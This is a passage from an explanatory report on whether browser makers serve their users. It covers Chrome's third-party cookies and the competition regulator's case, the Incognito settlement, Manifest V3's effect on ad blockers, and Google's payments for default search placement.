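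Publishers' losses also make Apple's decision look less brave. When Safari blocked third-party cookies, publishers could still sell tracked advertising to Chrome's far more numerous users. If Chrome had done the same, publishers would have had no larger browser audience to turn to.

### Why a competition regulator got involved

Google's second serious problem was that removing third-party cookies might have given it an advantage over its rivals in advertising. They depend on these cookies more than Google does, because Google can recognise anyone who signs in to its search engine, Gmail or YouTube. A privacy measure that applied equally to every advertising company would therefore have hurt Google's competitors most.

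The CMA began an investigation in January 2021. It later said it had been concerned that Google might stop others from tracking people while continuing to do so itself, use Chrome to favour its own advertising services, and give people too little choice over how it used their data (CMA, 2025). The CMA never ruled that Google had broken the law, but in February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from the company. Google had to consult other companies, avoid designing the Sandbox in its own favour, and limit its advertising business's use of data once the cookies were gone. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, Google appointed ING Bank to monitor some of these commitments.

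The 2024 tests gave the CMA's worry some support. They provided some evidence that Google's own sites would lose less than its business of selling ads elsewhere, although YouTube's losses were similar to those of some outside advertising companies.

Google's commitments to the CMA allowed it to remove third-party cookies if it met certain conditions, so the CMA did not make Google keep them. But the process took years and gave the plan's opponents a forum. When Google dropped the plan and the CMA proposed to release it from the commitments, all fifteen organisations that responded objected, mostly because they feared Google might change its mind. Still, MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* quotes the co-founder of the group whose complaint had led to the case as calling the decision "a victory for the Open Web", though it was less clear that people who use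 Chrome had benefited.

This is good evidence for the structural view. The competition problem arose because one company owned both the leading browser and a leading advertising business. An owner with no advertising business could have blocked third-party cookies in Chrome without gaining an advantage over anyone. So the ownership was an obstacle even if Google's engineers wanted to protect users, as many probably did.

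### Chrome's cookies in late 2026

Chrome still accepts third-party cookies by default. Users can block them under "Privacy and security" (InternetUA, *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie*, 2026), and Incognito blocks them automatically. Websites can still see the user's IP address, even in Incognito.

Google kept one part of the Sandbox that works much like Firefox's protection. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CHIPS*, describes a label that tells the browser to file a cookie under two names, the company's and the site's. In Chrome, the company setting the cookie chooses whether to add the label, so a company that wants to track people can leave it off.

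Grib and colleagues found that in Chrome, outside companies set ordinary cookies on about 70% of websites and separated ones on about 40%. In Firefox, they set separated cookies on about 70% of sites and almost no ordinary ones. Google's DoubleClick set ordinary cookies on about 55% of sites in Chrome and separated ones on about 12%, so Google's advertising business made little use of the protection that Google's browser team was recommending.

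Chrome fails the loyalty test here, because Firefox shows the same websites while keeping these cookies separate. Siding with users would cost publishers money, which gives Google a reason to hesitate. But most Chrome users have never had a clear chance to say whether they would accept that cost.

Google has also softened its position on fingerprinting. In 2019, it called the practice wrong because users can't control it. In February 2025, it relaxed its rules to let advertisers use IP addresses and similar signals more freely. Britain's privacy regulator called the change irresponsible.

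### Incognito and honesty

Incognito, Chrome's private mode, deletes a session's history and cookies when the user closes it. Its opening page used to tell people that they could browse privately, and warned that websites, employers and internet providers might still see what they did, but it didn't mention Google. Many websites contain Google's analytics or advertising code, which sent data to Google during Incognito sessions too.

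Users sued Google over Incognito mode in June 2020. Google argued that they had consented, since it had disclosed that websites might see their activity. In August 2023, the judge refused to dismiss the case on that basis, because Google had never explicitly told users that it was collecting this data itself. The plaintiffs had also obtained a 2021 email in which Google's marketing chief told its chief executive that Incognito was "not truly private".

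In a 2024 settlement, Google agreed to delete or anonymise billions of records, rewrite its explanations of Incognito, and keep blocking third-party cookies in that mode by default for five years. It denied wrongdoing and paid the users nothing, though they could still sue individually.

Capadisli thinks an honest browser must not only avoid lies but also make it obvious when something sensitive is happening. Chrome's page fell well short of this. People misunderstand private browsing in other browsers too. In 2018, researchers in Chicago and Hannover tested several browsers' explanations of it and found that none corrected most of the mistakes. But Google profited from the mistaken belief that it wasn't watching, and could have corrected that belief by adding its own name to the page's list of those who might be.

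### How much does funding explain?

Google's wish to protect its income only partly explains why it kept third-party cookies. Placing ads on other companies' sites brought Google about $30 billion in 2024, less than a tenth of its parent's revenue. Search and YouTube brought in far more, and the CMA feared that removing cookies would strengthen Google against its rivals. A company that cared only about its advertising profits might therefore have removed the cookies.

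Funding explains more about how Google approached the problem. Apple and Mozilla mainly asked whether websites would still work without third-party cookies. Google also asked whether targeted advertising would still work, and spent six years trying to make sure it would. When Google couldn't satisfy advertisers, publishers and regulators at once, it left third-party cookies on by default for users, which suited the advertising industry.

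Apple earns money from advertising, yet its browser blocks third-party cookies, which suggests that advertising money doesn't always corrupt a browser. Apple takes search payments from Google and sells its own ads, mainly in the App Store. But search ads depend mostly on what people type, and App Store ads on what they do in Apple's own services. Neither needs third-party cookies, so Apple could block them without losing much revenue. It may even have gained, since tracking prevention helps sell iPhones and weakens other advertising companies. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it had imposed its tracking prompt on apps, which suggests that a company doesn't need to run the largest advertising business to abuse privacy measures.

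Mozilla's history is harder to explain by income. In February 2013, it planned to adopt Safari's original cookie rule. Advertisers protested, and in May Mozilla postponed the change, saying the rule blocked some cookies people wanted and allowed others they didn't. It never made that rule the default. In 2019, it turned on stronger protection for everyone. Google was Mozilla's main source of income both times, but by then Safari had shown that the web could work under stricter rules, and Firefox had lost many users to Chrome, so Mozilla needed to give people a reason to choose it. This fits the market view quite well, although most people stayed with Chrome.

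Brave sells advertising and blocks trackers by default. It can do both because it chooses ads on the user's device, without following people through third-party cookies. So a company that sells advertising can protect people from tracking if its advertising doesn't depend on tracking. Apple and Mozilla also block third-party cookies, but this was an easier choice for them because it never seriously threatened the search payments they receive.

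## Who decides what an ad blocker may do? Extensions and Chrome's Manifest V3

People who want more protection than their browser gives them can install an ad blocker. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly a third of internet users have one. But between 2018 and 2026, Google replaced the function that Chrome's ad blockers relied on most.

For people who use the standard settings, ad blocking in Chrome mostly hasn't become much worse so far, although many people expected it to. Google now has far more say over how ad blockers work, however, and uBlock Origin, which had about 34 million users on Chrome in 2024, no longer runs there.

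### How an ad blocker works

An ad blocker compares what a page is about to load with a filter list. The best-known list, EasyList, has more than 60,000 rules. One rule might look like this:

`||ads.example^$third-party`

The two bars make the rule match ads.example and all its subdomains, and the caret marks where the domain name has to end. The last part limits the rule to requests that come from other companies' sites. When someone opens news.example, the blocker stops the request to ads.example, so the advertising network never receives the reader's cookie or IP address. Someone who types ads.example into the address bar can still visit it.

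Stopping requests leaves empty boxes on the page, and some ads come from the publisher's own computers along with the articles. Filter lists therefore also contain hiding rules. The rule `news.example##.sponsored` hides every part of a news.example page that the site's code labels "sponsored". The browser may still download the hidden material, so hiding rules do little to prevent tracking. Some blockers also insert short scripts, for instance to stop a page from detecting them.

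### Who decides which ads are acceptable

Volunteers maintain EasyList in public, and anyone who disagrees with a rule can copy the list and change it. But Gamba and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary browsing never triggered about 90% of the list's rules for blocking requests, and that mistaken rules could stay in place for weeks or months.

In 2011, Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, began allowing some ads by default. Its Acceptable Ads programme let through ads that met its criteria for size, position, animation and labelling, though users could turn the programme off. Most sites could join for free, but large ones paid Eyeo a fee, usually 30% of the extra income from the ads it let through. Publishers sued in Germany, where the courts ruled that Eyeo could both block ads and charge for exceptions.

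An ad blocker that takes advertisers' money to show their ads sounds disloyal, but there are arguments for the practice. Many people object only to the worst ads, websites need income, and anyone who dislikes the exception can turn it off. But most people keep the default, and Eyeo earns more when they do.

Raymond Hill, who develops the rival blocker uBlock Origin, refused to take part. He argues on the project's page that ads, "unintrusive" or not, are only the visible part of what invades people's privacy on most sites. He doesn't accept donations either. uBlock Origin's users can add more lists, write their own rules, and use a point-and-click firewall to choose which companies each site may contact.

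Google co-founded the Coalition for Better Ads with publishers and advertising trade groups. In 2017 the coalition published standards based on surveys of which ads annoyed people. The standards ruled out pop-ups and videos that start playing with sound, among other formats. Chrome began enforcing them in 2018 and extended enforcement worldwide in 2019. It blocked all ads on sites that kept showing the banned formats.

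Chrome recognised those ads using rules from EasyList, so Google relied on the volunteers' work but not on their judgement about what to block. According to Gamba and colleagues, the coalition had no formal representatives of filter-list communities or consumers. Its standards covered how ads look and behave but not tracking, which suited a company that mostly sold text and banner ads. Still, Chrome's filter protected many people who would never have installed a blocker.

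### One rule under both systems

Every extension comes with a manifest, a file listing the functions it needs. Manifest V2 and Manifest V3 are successive versions of Chrome's rules for these files and the extensions they describe. Under Manifest V2, ad blockers used a function called webRequest, and the rule against ads.example worked like this:

1. Chrome prepared to fetch a script from ads.example, then paused and gave the ad blocker the details, including the address and the type of file.
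2. The ad blocker's own code searched its lists and found the matching rule.
3. The ad blocker instructed Chrome to cancel the request.

The code in the second step could apply any test that its developer knew how to write.

Manifest V3 replaces this with a function called declarativeNetRequest. The ad blocker hands Chrome its rules in advance, in a fixed format:

```
{
  "id": 1,
  "priority": 1,
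  "action": { "type": "block" },
  "condition": {
    "urlFilter": "||ads.example^",
    "domainType": "thirdParty"
  }
}
```

When the reader opens news.example, Chrome itself compares the request with the stored rules and blocks it, without needing to run any of the ad blocker's code. The reader gets the same result, and the ad blocker doesn't need to see which pages they visit. Google's developer reference page, *browser.declarativeNetRequest*, presents this as a gain for privacy.

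Google also limits how many rules an extension can have:

| Type of rule | How it reaches the browser | Limit for each extension |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Comes packaged with the extension | At least 30,000, in up to 100 lists, of which 50 can be on at once |
| Dynamic | The extension adds it while running, and Chrome keeps it | 30,000, including at most 5,000 that redirect requests or change their headers |
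| Session | The extension adds it while running, and Chrome deletes it on closing | 5,000 |

No more than 1,000 rules of each type can use regular expressions, a flexible way of describing patterns in text.

Chrome guarantees each extension at least 30,000 static rules, according to Google's reference page. An extension can use more if there is room in a pool shared by all the extensions in the browser, which Lukic and Papadopoulos put at 330,000 rules. But people often describe 30,000 as the maximum, and Lukic and Papadopoulos do too. A maximum of 30,000 would be less than half of EasyList.

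Google at first let an extension use only 10 lists at once and add only 5,000 rules while running. AdGuard, another ad blocker, showed that popular lists changed more than 2,600 times a week. It also found that 5% of its users had added their own lists, and that a quarter of those had more than 5,000 rules in them. Google responded by allowing 50 lists, more than the 20 developers had requested, and 30,000 added rules, as it describes in *Improving content filtering in Manifest V3* (2023). It kept the 5,000-rule limit for redirects, because a dishonest extension could use them to send shoppers through links that earned it a commission. AdGuard's data suggested that 98–99% of its rules would qualify for the higher limit.

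### What blockers can no longer do

The number of rules now matters less than what they can express. Suppose an extension blocks any company it has seen tracking the user on three sites. Under Manifest V2, it could check its count when the third site tried to contact the company, and cancel that request. Under Manifest V3, an extension with the right permissions can still watch requests and keep count, but it can't make Chrome wait while it decides. It can only add a rule that blocks the company from then on.

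Some existing rules were also hard to translate. Filter lists can cover all of a company's national sites with a single pattern such as "google.*". Manifest V3 had no equivalent when Hill began converting his lists, according to the release notes for uBlock Origin Lite 0.1.22.10185, so he could keep only part of each such rule.

Google has filled several of these gaps. GitLab's *MV3 filter capabilities*, an undated test of Adblock Plus, found that ordinary blocking and hiding worked but rules based on a server's response headers did not. Chrome has supported such rules since version 128. Rules also could not always test which site the reader was visiting. If news.example contained a frame from a video company, and that frame loaded an image from a third company, a rule could test which frame had requested the image but not whether the reader was on news.example. Lukic and Papadopoulos list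 this among the problems that remained, but Google fixed it in Chrome 141, as Vandyke (2025) told developers in *PSA*.

Updates can also be slower. A Manifest V2 blocker could download a new filter list at any time. Under Manifest V3, static rules change only when the developer releases a new version through Chrome's store, although Google offers a faster review for some releases. Adblock Plus gets around the delay by downloading list changes separately. uBlock Origin Lite packages its lists with the extension, so its users have to wait for the next version.

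### From announcement to removal

The change took almost eight years. The dates below come from Lukic and Papadopoulos and from Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. The dates for the workarounds come from Android Authority's *Is uBlock Origin dead on Chrome?* (2025) and The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin and every other Manifest V2*.

| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
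| November 2018 | Announced Manifest V3 |
| December 2020 | Released it to developers for testing |
| January 2022 | Stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions in its store |
| June 2024 | Began warning users of Chrome's test versions |
| October 2024 | Began turning off Manifest V2 extensions in ordinary Chrome, though users could turn them back on |
| July 2025 | Stopped letting users turn them back on |
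| October 2025 | Removed the hidden settings that some people had used to keep them, in Chrome 142 |
| June 2026 | Removed the last workaround, a command that people could add to Chrome's shortcut, in Chrome 150 |
| August 2026 | Deleted all remaining Manifest V2 extensions from its store |

Google had planned to finish much sooner. In 2022, gHacks' *uBlock Origin Minus* gave the cut-off as January 2023 for most users and June 2023 for businesses. Google paused the plan after developers complained that Manifest V3 wasn't ready. When Google resumed the plan, its *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* quoted AdGuard's technology chief, Andrey Meshkov, who praised the browser teams for listening and was "very hopeful" about the new system.

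People who run Chrome 138 or older can keep a Manifest V2 extension they have already installed, but they can't update it. They also go without Chrome's later security fixes, which is a serious risk to take for a better ad blocker.

uBlock Origin has no Manifest V3 version, although some websites say it does. Hill's project page lists current versions only for Firefox and for Chromium browsers that still accept Manifest V2, and marks the Chrome version as removed. For Manifest V3, he makes a separate and more limited extension, uBlock Origin Lite. Google may have contributed to the confusion, because its *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) included uBlock Origin among the blockers with Manifest V3 versions.

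Lite has one real advantage: users can install it without giving it permission to read and change data on every site, according to the Chrome Web Store's *uBlock Origin Lite*. This is also why it does less at first, though users can grant it more access. Hill has since added custom filters, which early versions lacked.

### Was the change justified?

Google's best argument is security. Under Manifest V2, an extension with broad permissions could see every address its user visited and alter what came back. Ad blockers needed this power, but dishonest extensions could have it too, and some stole data, inserted their own ads or used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Users have no easy way to tell honest extensions from dishonest ones, and an honest developer can sell a popular extension to someone dishonest. If Chrome does the blocking itself, people don't have to trust the extension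 as much.

Google also argued that Manifest V3 would make Chrome faster. Manifest V2 extensions could keep a hidden page running permanently in the background. Manifest V3 extensions instead use a "service worker", which starts when needed and normally stops after 30 seconds without work. This saves memory, which Google gives as a key reason for the change.

The performance argument is fairly weak for ad blockers. Lukic and Papadopoulos cite a 2020 study by Borgolte and Feamster, which found that Manifest V2 ad blockers didn't slow browsers significantly. Ad blocker developers worried that ads would slip through while a service worker was restarting. Some have redesigned their software to avoid this, and Eyeo interrupts its service workers during testing to check that filtering continues.

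EFF, which called Manifest V3 deceitful and threatening in 2021, pointed out a flaw in the security argument. Chrome still lets extensions observe requests, though not block them this way, if the user gives permission, so a dishonest extension can still collect people's browsing histories. Manifest V3 also bans extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, which probably protects better against spyware because Google can inspect the code before people install it. Google could have introduced that ban and kept the old blocking function.

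Under Manifest V3, an extension can still use webRequest to block requests if an employer or school installs it on computers it manages. Google had a reason to make this exception, because such organisations can check software more carefully than most people do. But the exception also shows that Google was willing to let somebody accept the risk. It could have let ordinary users do the same after a clear warning, even if some would have clicked through without reading it.

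None of this proves that Google set out to weaken ad blockers. It had a motive, since its parent company has warned investors that ad-blocking technology could hurt its business. But Google also allowed more than twice as many active lists as ad blocker developers requested, which a company trying to destroy ad blockers would be unlikely to do. Lukic and Papadopoulos reasonably conclude that outsiders can't see enough of Google's decision-making to settle the question, though they could measure what happened to the ad blockers.

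### How well the new blockers work

Lukic and Papadopoulos compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of the ad blockers Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin (whose V3 version is uBlock Origin Lite). They started with 1,000 popular sites that used a common system for auctioning ads, and ran five rounds of tests beginning in May 2025. They obtained results from 924 of the sites in every round.

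Ten copies of Chrome opened each site's homepage at the same time from a European home IP address. One had no ad blocker, eight had one each, and the last had all four Manifest V3 blockers. Each copy accepted cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled down it. The researchers then counted how many fewer ads and trackers appeared in each copy than in the one without a blocker.

On average, the Manifest V2 blockers removed 1.46 ads per site and the Manifest V3 blockers removed 1.42. The difference was not statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from Adblock Plus. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the switch to Manifest V3 is unlikely to reduce the average number of ads blocked by much more than a tenth.

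The results for trackers were slightly better under Manifest V3:

| Ad blocker | Trackers blocked per site, Manifest V2 | Trackers blocked per site, Manifest V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| AdGuard | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Stands | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| uBlock Origin / Lite | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| Average | 14.5 | 16.3 |

The average gain of about 1.8 trackers was statistically significant, but it came entirely from Adblock Plus and Stands, whose makers may have improved their rules or settings at the same time. In a second sample of 185 sites, including much less popular ones, the two groups didn't differ significantly on ads or trackers. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), an earlier version of the paper based on 114 sites, also found no significant overall difference. So the study gives little reason to think that Manifest V3 itself makes blockers better.

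The result for uBlock Origin is the most useful because it was the strongest blocker tested and its users had the most to lose. With standard settings, uBlock Origin Lite did as well as the original on these pages. Running all four Manifest V3 blockers together also worked as well as running Lite alone, so the shared limit on rules caused no visible problems.

The researchers did find one clear drawback of the Manifest V3 blockers. When two people compared screenshots from 100 pairs of visits, they found empty boxes in place of ads in 21–22% of them with the Manifest V3 blockers and in none with the Manifest V2 blockers. They saw no notable difference in how often the blockers broke pages or let ads flicker into view.

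This is good evidence that the early predictions of disaster were wrong. The researchers had no ties to Google or to the makers of ad blockers, and they checked their results in several ways, including by comparing both uBlock versions on 824 sites in Firefox.

### What the experiment left out

The experiment used each blocker's standard settings, so it couldn't measure the effect on people who write their own rules or use uBlock Origin's firewall. In *Privacy vs. Profit*, a privacy forum reply to the earlier version of the paper, TinFoilHat (2025) listed features like these that Lite lacked. Hill has since restored some of them. Only a small minority of people use these features, but some of them also maintain the filter lists that everyone else relies on, so making their work harder could eventually affect other users.

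The experiment also could not show how quickly blockers respond when a site changes its ads to get past them. The researchers left out sites that blocked ad blockers or automated browsers, where speed matters most. They also reset the browser before each visit, which probably gave the Manifest V2 blockers little chance to benefit from downloading fresh lists. A blocker with slightly old rules can work very well on the average news homepage but fail for several days on a video site that changes its code every week.

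The study had other limits. It covered only homepages, mostly of popular sites, and counted display ads but not video ads. European privacy law probably reduced the number of trackers on those pages. Lukic and Papadopoulos acknowledge that Chrome's rule limits might do more harm on obscure sites, where blockers depend on rarely used rules. They also warn that Google could change its extension system again, or that the burden of adapting could drive some developers out.

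### Leaving Chrome

People who want the full uBlock Origin can switch to Firefox. Mozilla supports both versions of the manifest and has announced no plans to drop the older one. Hill's page has recommended Firefox since before Chrome's change, because Firefox gives extensions some functions that Chrome never offered. For example, uBlock Origin on Firefox can look up who operates an address such as metrics.news.example, and so catch some trackers disguised by a publisher's name. It also works in Firefox on Android phones, where Chrome has long had no extensions.

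Brave instead built ad blocking into the browser. Its blocker uses the same community filter lists but isn't an extension, so Google's limits on extensions don't apply to it. Brave has also made special arrangements to keep four Manifest V2 extensions working, including uBlock Origin and AdGuard. But Brave builds on Google's code, so it has to do more work to support Manifest V2 as Google removes it.

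Other browsers built on that code are less dependable alternatives. Microsoft plans to finish moving Edge's ordinary users to Manifest V3 by the end of 2026. Opera promised to keep supporting the older extensions, but TechSpot reported in June that it would soon be unable to. In *uBlock Origin extension bypasses no longer working in Chrome*, Brinkmann (2026) also doubted whether Brave, Vivaldi and Opera could all keep their promises once Google had removed the code that supports those extensions.

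Switching browsers is a lot to ask of someone who was happy with Chrome and only wanted to keep an ad blocker. Switching is free, and a new browser can usually import bookmarks and passwords. But some sites work properly only in Chrome, other favourite extensions may not be available, and people can't always choose the browser on a work computer.

Some people may have switched to Firefox anyway, since its share of desktop use rose while Google was removing the last workarounds, though the increase could have other causes. Chrome remains far ahead, so switching seems to put little pressure on Google, but it works quite well for people who care a lot about ad blocking.

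Firefox has gatekeepers too. In 2024, uBlock Origin Lite disappeared from Mozilla's add-on store after a disagreement with Hill, but people could still install it manually, and the full uBlock Origin stayed in the store.

### Who has the final say

The strongest objection to Manifest V3 is about control, since the measured harm to most users is small. Before, a developer who thought of a new way to recognise ads could write the code and release it. Now, if Chrome's rule format can't express the idea, the developer has to persuade Google to extend the format. Google has often agreed, but sometimes only after years. It announced Manifest V3 in 2018, and developers couldn't write rules based on the site in the address bar until 2025.

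Google makes these decisions while earning most of its money from advertising. It also has to consider security and speed, and it discusses changes with other browser makers and extension developers in a W3C group. But nobody in that group can overrule Google about Chrome. If Google refused a feature that would cost it a lot of advertising income, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the lost income was the reason.

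Users could once choose to trust Hill's code with everything they did in Chrome. Making that choice for an extension was sometimes risky, because some other developers didn't deserve the same trust. Google has now taken the choice away from ordinary users but still offers it to their employers.

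## Do payments for the default search engine change whom a browser serves?

Google pays Apple and Mozilla a share of what it earns from their users' searches, in return for being the default search engine in Safari and Firefox.

Payments for the default search engine clearly weakened competition between search engines, and an American judge ruled in 2024 that the deals behind them were illegal. There is much less evidence that they turned browser makers against their users. The payments also keep Firefox in business, so banning them could leave people with fewer browsers to choose from.

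### From a search to a payment

Suppose someone types "best blender" into Safari's address bar. Safari sends the words to Google, which shows advertisements with the results. If the person clicks on a shop's advertisement, the shop pays Google, perhaps $2, and Google passes part of that to Apple. An economist testifying for Google revealed at the 2023 trial that Apple's share was 36%, so Apple would get 72 cents.

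Google earns nothing from most searches. In its opening brief on appeal, Google (2026) says that only 20% of queries are commercial. It doesn't try to sell advertising to someone who searches for "how to perform CPR". So 1,000 searches might lead to 50 paid clicks and bring in $100, and Apple would get $36 of that.

A rival can't necessarily win the default by offering a larger share. Microsoft offered Apple 100% of the advertising revenue if it made Bing the default, but Apple still expected to earn less. It thought many users would abandon Bing for Google, and that Bing was worse at making money from the searches it kept. An example with invented figures, apart from the two revenue shares, shows how this could happen:

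| For every 1,000 searches in Safari | Google is the default | Bing is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that stay with the default | 1,000 | 600 |
| Advertising revenue per 1,000 searches | $100 | $50 |
| Total revenue | $100 | $30 |
| Apple's share | 36% | 100% |
| Apple's income | $36 | $30 |

Under such a deal, a browser maker earns more when its users search more, click on more advertisements and leave the default alone.

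### How much Google pays

Google's first agreement with Apple, in 2002, let Apple offer Google's search engine in Safari without making it the default, and Google shared no revenue. Google began paying for default status in 2005, after becoming worried that Yahoo might replace it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief presents one side of the case, but its figures come from the judge's findings.

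By 2021, Google was paying browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile networks $26.3 billion a year. That was almost four times all its other search costs combined, and about 18% of the $146 billion it earned from search advertising.

Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, equal to about a sixth of Apple's operating profit. Mozilla depends far more on Google's payments, though they are much smaller. Its finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google, whose Chrome browser is Firefox's biggest rival, therefore provided roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

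### Did the payments reduce competition in search?

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. He accepted that Google had the best search engine and had earned much of its lead through good engineering and by preparing for mobile phones earlier than Microsoft. But he found that it had also shut rivals out of the best way to reach users, for years at a time.

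About half of American searches went through defaults that Google had paid for or secured through its Android licences. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves. This volume matters because search engines improve by recording what people search for and which results they click on. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of such data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Better results brought Google more users and more advertising revenue, which helped it pay for the next round of defaults.

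Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, shows how hard it was for newcomers to compete. It raised enough money to build its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries without another search engine. But it closed within four years of launching, which Mehta found was partly because it had to rely on less efficient ways of reaching people. Meanwhile, Google could raise text ad prices, often by 5–15% at a time, without considering what its competitors charged.

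Google vice-president Mulholland (2026) wrote in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". Google points out that it already had 80% of American searches in 2009, and that "Google.com" is one of the most popular searches on Bing. It also argues that Apple and Mozilla had their own reasons for wanting a single default, and that nobody has shown either would have preferred another search engine without the deals.

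The Justice Department replies that Apple and Mozilla were comparing Google with rivals that its deals had already weakened. Both sides could be right. Apple may have made a sensible choice at every renewal, while each renewal made it harder for another search engine to become good enough to win the next one.

This is strong evidence that the payments reduced competition, but it doesn't show how large Google would be without them. Mehta didn't estimate this, and the U.S. Department of Justice argues that the law didn't require him to.

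### How strongly defaults hold people

The payments would matter little if people who disliked the default simply changed it. Google handles 80% of searches on Windows computers, even though these come with Microsoft's Edge, which uses Bing, largely because people install Chrome, where Google is the default. Within Edge, Mehta found, Bing had about 80% of searches and Google only 20%. People who stay with Edge may like Microsoft's products more than most, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

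A better test came in late 2014, when Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox for American users. In the first weeks, according to StatCounter, Yahoo had about 32% of searches in the new version of Firefox, compared with 10% in the previous one. Google had about 61% in the new version and 82% in the old one. The change of default seems to have shifted roughly a fifth of searches, while most people kept using Google or went back to it. Firefox users had all chosen a browser that didn't come with their computer, so they were probably more willing than most people to change a setting.

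Mozilla later tested other defaults, including Bing. Google's brief says a substantial number of users went back to Google within days, and Mozilla concluded that switching to Bing would make it miss its revenue targets.

The most careful evidence comes from a field experiment by Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited Americans who used desktop computers and randomly assigned them to different groups:

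- **Choosing.** Google users in one group had to pick a search engine. This raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of changing a setting wasn't what kept most of them with Google.
- **Trying Bing.** The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks and then let them choose. Of the Google users who accepted, 33% wanted to keep using Bing, and on average they thought better of it than before.
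- **A new default.** In a further group, the researchers paid people to accept Bing as their default but left them free to switch back. Many never did, which the researchers attribute mainly to inattention.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share among Google users would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs about its quality and nothing discouraged them from switching. Most would still use Google. The experiment excluded phones, where changing the default can be harder, and people who refused the payment may have disliked Bing more than those who accepted it.

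These results suggest that defaults are powerful even when people are free to change them, but that asking people to choose may achieve little if they have never tried the alternatives. Europe's experience is similar. After the European Commission fined Google over Android in 2018, Google began showing a choice of search engines on new Android phones, at first auctioning the places beside its own. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) compared search engines' shares before and after such changes, and found that Google lost less than one percentage point in Europe but more than ten in Russia, where people already knew and liked Yandex, a local rival.

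Screens offering a choice of browser may have done more. After Apple had to show iPhone users in the European Union such a screen in 2024, Mozilla reported that Firefox's daily users on iPhones had roughly doubled in Germany and France. But Firefox started from a very small share, and these are Mozilla's own figures.

Google's own estimates also suggest that defaults matter. In 2020, it calculated that it would lose 60–80% of its searches on iPhones if it stopped being the default in Safari. It would have had much less reason to pay Apple billions of dollars a year if it had expected nearly everyone to switch back.

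### Have the payments turned browser makers against their users?

W3C's note on user agents accepts that a browser can take payment and remain loyal to its user. Google is also a reasonable default, since most people prefer it. Apple's study in 2021 found Google better than Bing everywhere people could search on Apple's devices. A browser maker that took no money might have chosen Google too.

But the deal with Google did limit what Apple could offer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the option to make other search engines the default and still receive a share of revenue. Google refused, and Apple kept Google as the only default in Safari, though users could still change the setting themselves.

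Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, testified that he and his colleagues had about 20 meetings and calls with Apple in 2018 and 2019 about making it the default in Safari's private mode. He believed that the Google contract had prevented this. But John Giannandrea, then a senior Apple executive, had called the change "probably a bad idea" because DuckDuckGo got much of its information from Bing, which made him doubt that it was as private as it claimed. The contract was an obstacle, but Apple might have refused even without it.

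Google also worried about Safari's suggestions, which could answer some questions before the user reached a search engine. Google's 2016 contract with Apple required Apple to keep using Google in a way "substantially similar" to before. Apple continued to offer suggestions, but expanding them so much that Google lost many searches could have put Google's payments to Apple at risk.

Mehta also found that the payments helped to keep Apple from building its own search engine. Google replied that there was "zero evidence" Apple would have entered the market if the contract had merely stopped being exclusive. Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, gave other reasons for staying out, including the cost and Apple's reluctance to build the advertising business that a search engine would need. These reasons are believable, but Apple has little incentive to reconsider them while it receives $20 billion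 a year for sending its users to Google.

There is less evidence that the payments led browser makers to withhold privacy protections. Safari and Firefox blocked third-party cookies while taking Google's money, although doing so barely threatened those payments. None of the main harms Mehta identified in his ruling involved Apple or Mozilla withholding a privacy protection.

A harder test would be a feature that reduced Apple's and Mozilla's own income, such as hiding search advertisements by default. Neither company does this, though users can add a blocker. The feature would cost the companies money, but that doesn't prove they left it out for that reason.

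Safari has also long limited people to a short list of search engines that Apple selects. Firefox lets people add almost any search engine, which shows that Safari could easily offer more choice. Apple may limit the list because it wants a simple menu, or because it earns money from the companies on it. For someone whose preferred search engine is missing, the result is the same either way.

The clearest case of a payment moving a browser away from what its users wanted is Yahoo's 2014 deal with Mozilla, in which Yahoo paid to become Firefox's default search engine. The deal included a promise to honour Do Not Track for Firefox users, but Muhlheim testified that users disliked Yahoo's search engine "almost immediately". Yahoo then added more advertisements to raise revenue, which made its results worse to use. Mozilla went back to Google in 2017. Users could avoid Yahoo by changing a setting,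 but Mozilla had left that work to them because of a commercial deal.

Overall, the payments seem to have affected which search engines Apple and Mozilla offered and promoted, more than how their browsers handled users' data.

### What the judge ordered

The main remedies in *United States v. Google LLC*, announced on 2 September 2025, allowed Google to keep paying for default placement but banned exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app (Mehta, 2025). A company that takes Google's money can now also distribute rival search engines, browsers and AI products. Google can't make payment for distributing one of its products depend on the company also accepting another.

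The judge included AI products in his ruling because chatbots had begun to answer questions that people previously took to search engines, and he didn't want Google to use the same methods in AI. He also limited how long a payment could tie a company to Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that the final judgment, issued on 5 December, would require Google to renegotiate default contracts for both search and AI apps every year.

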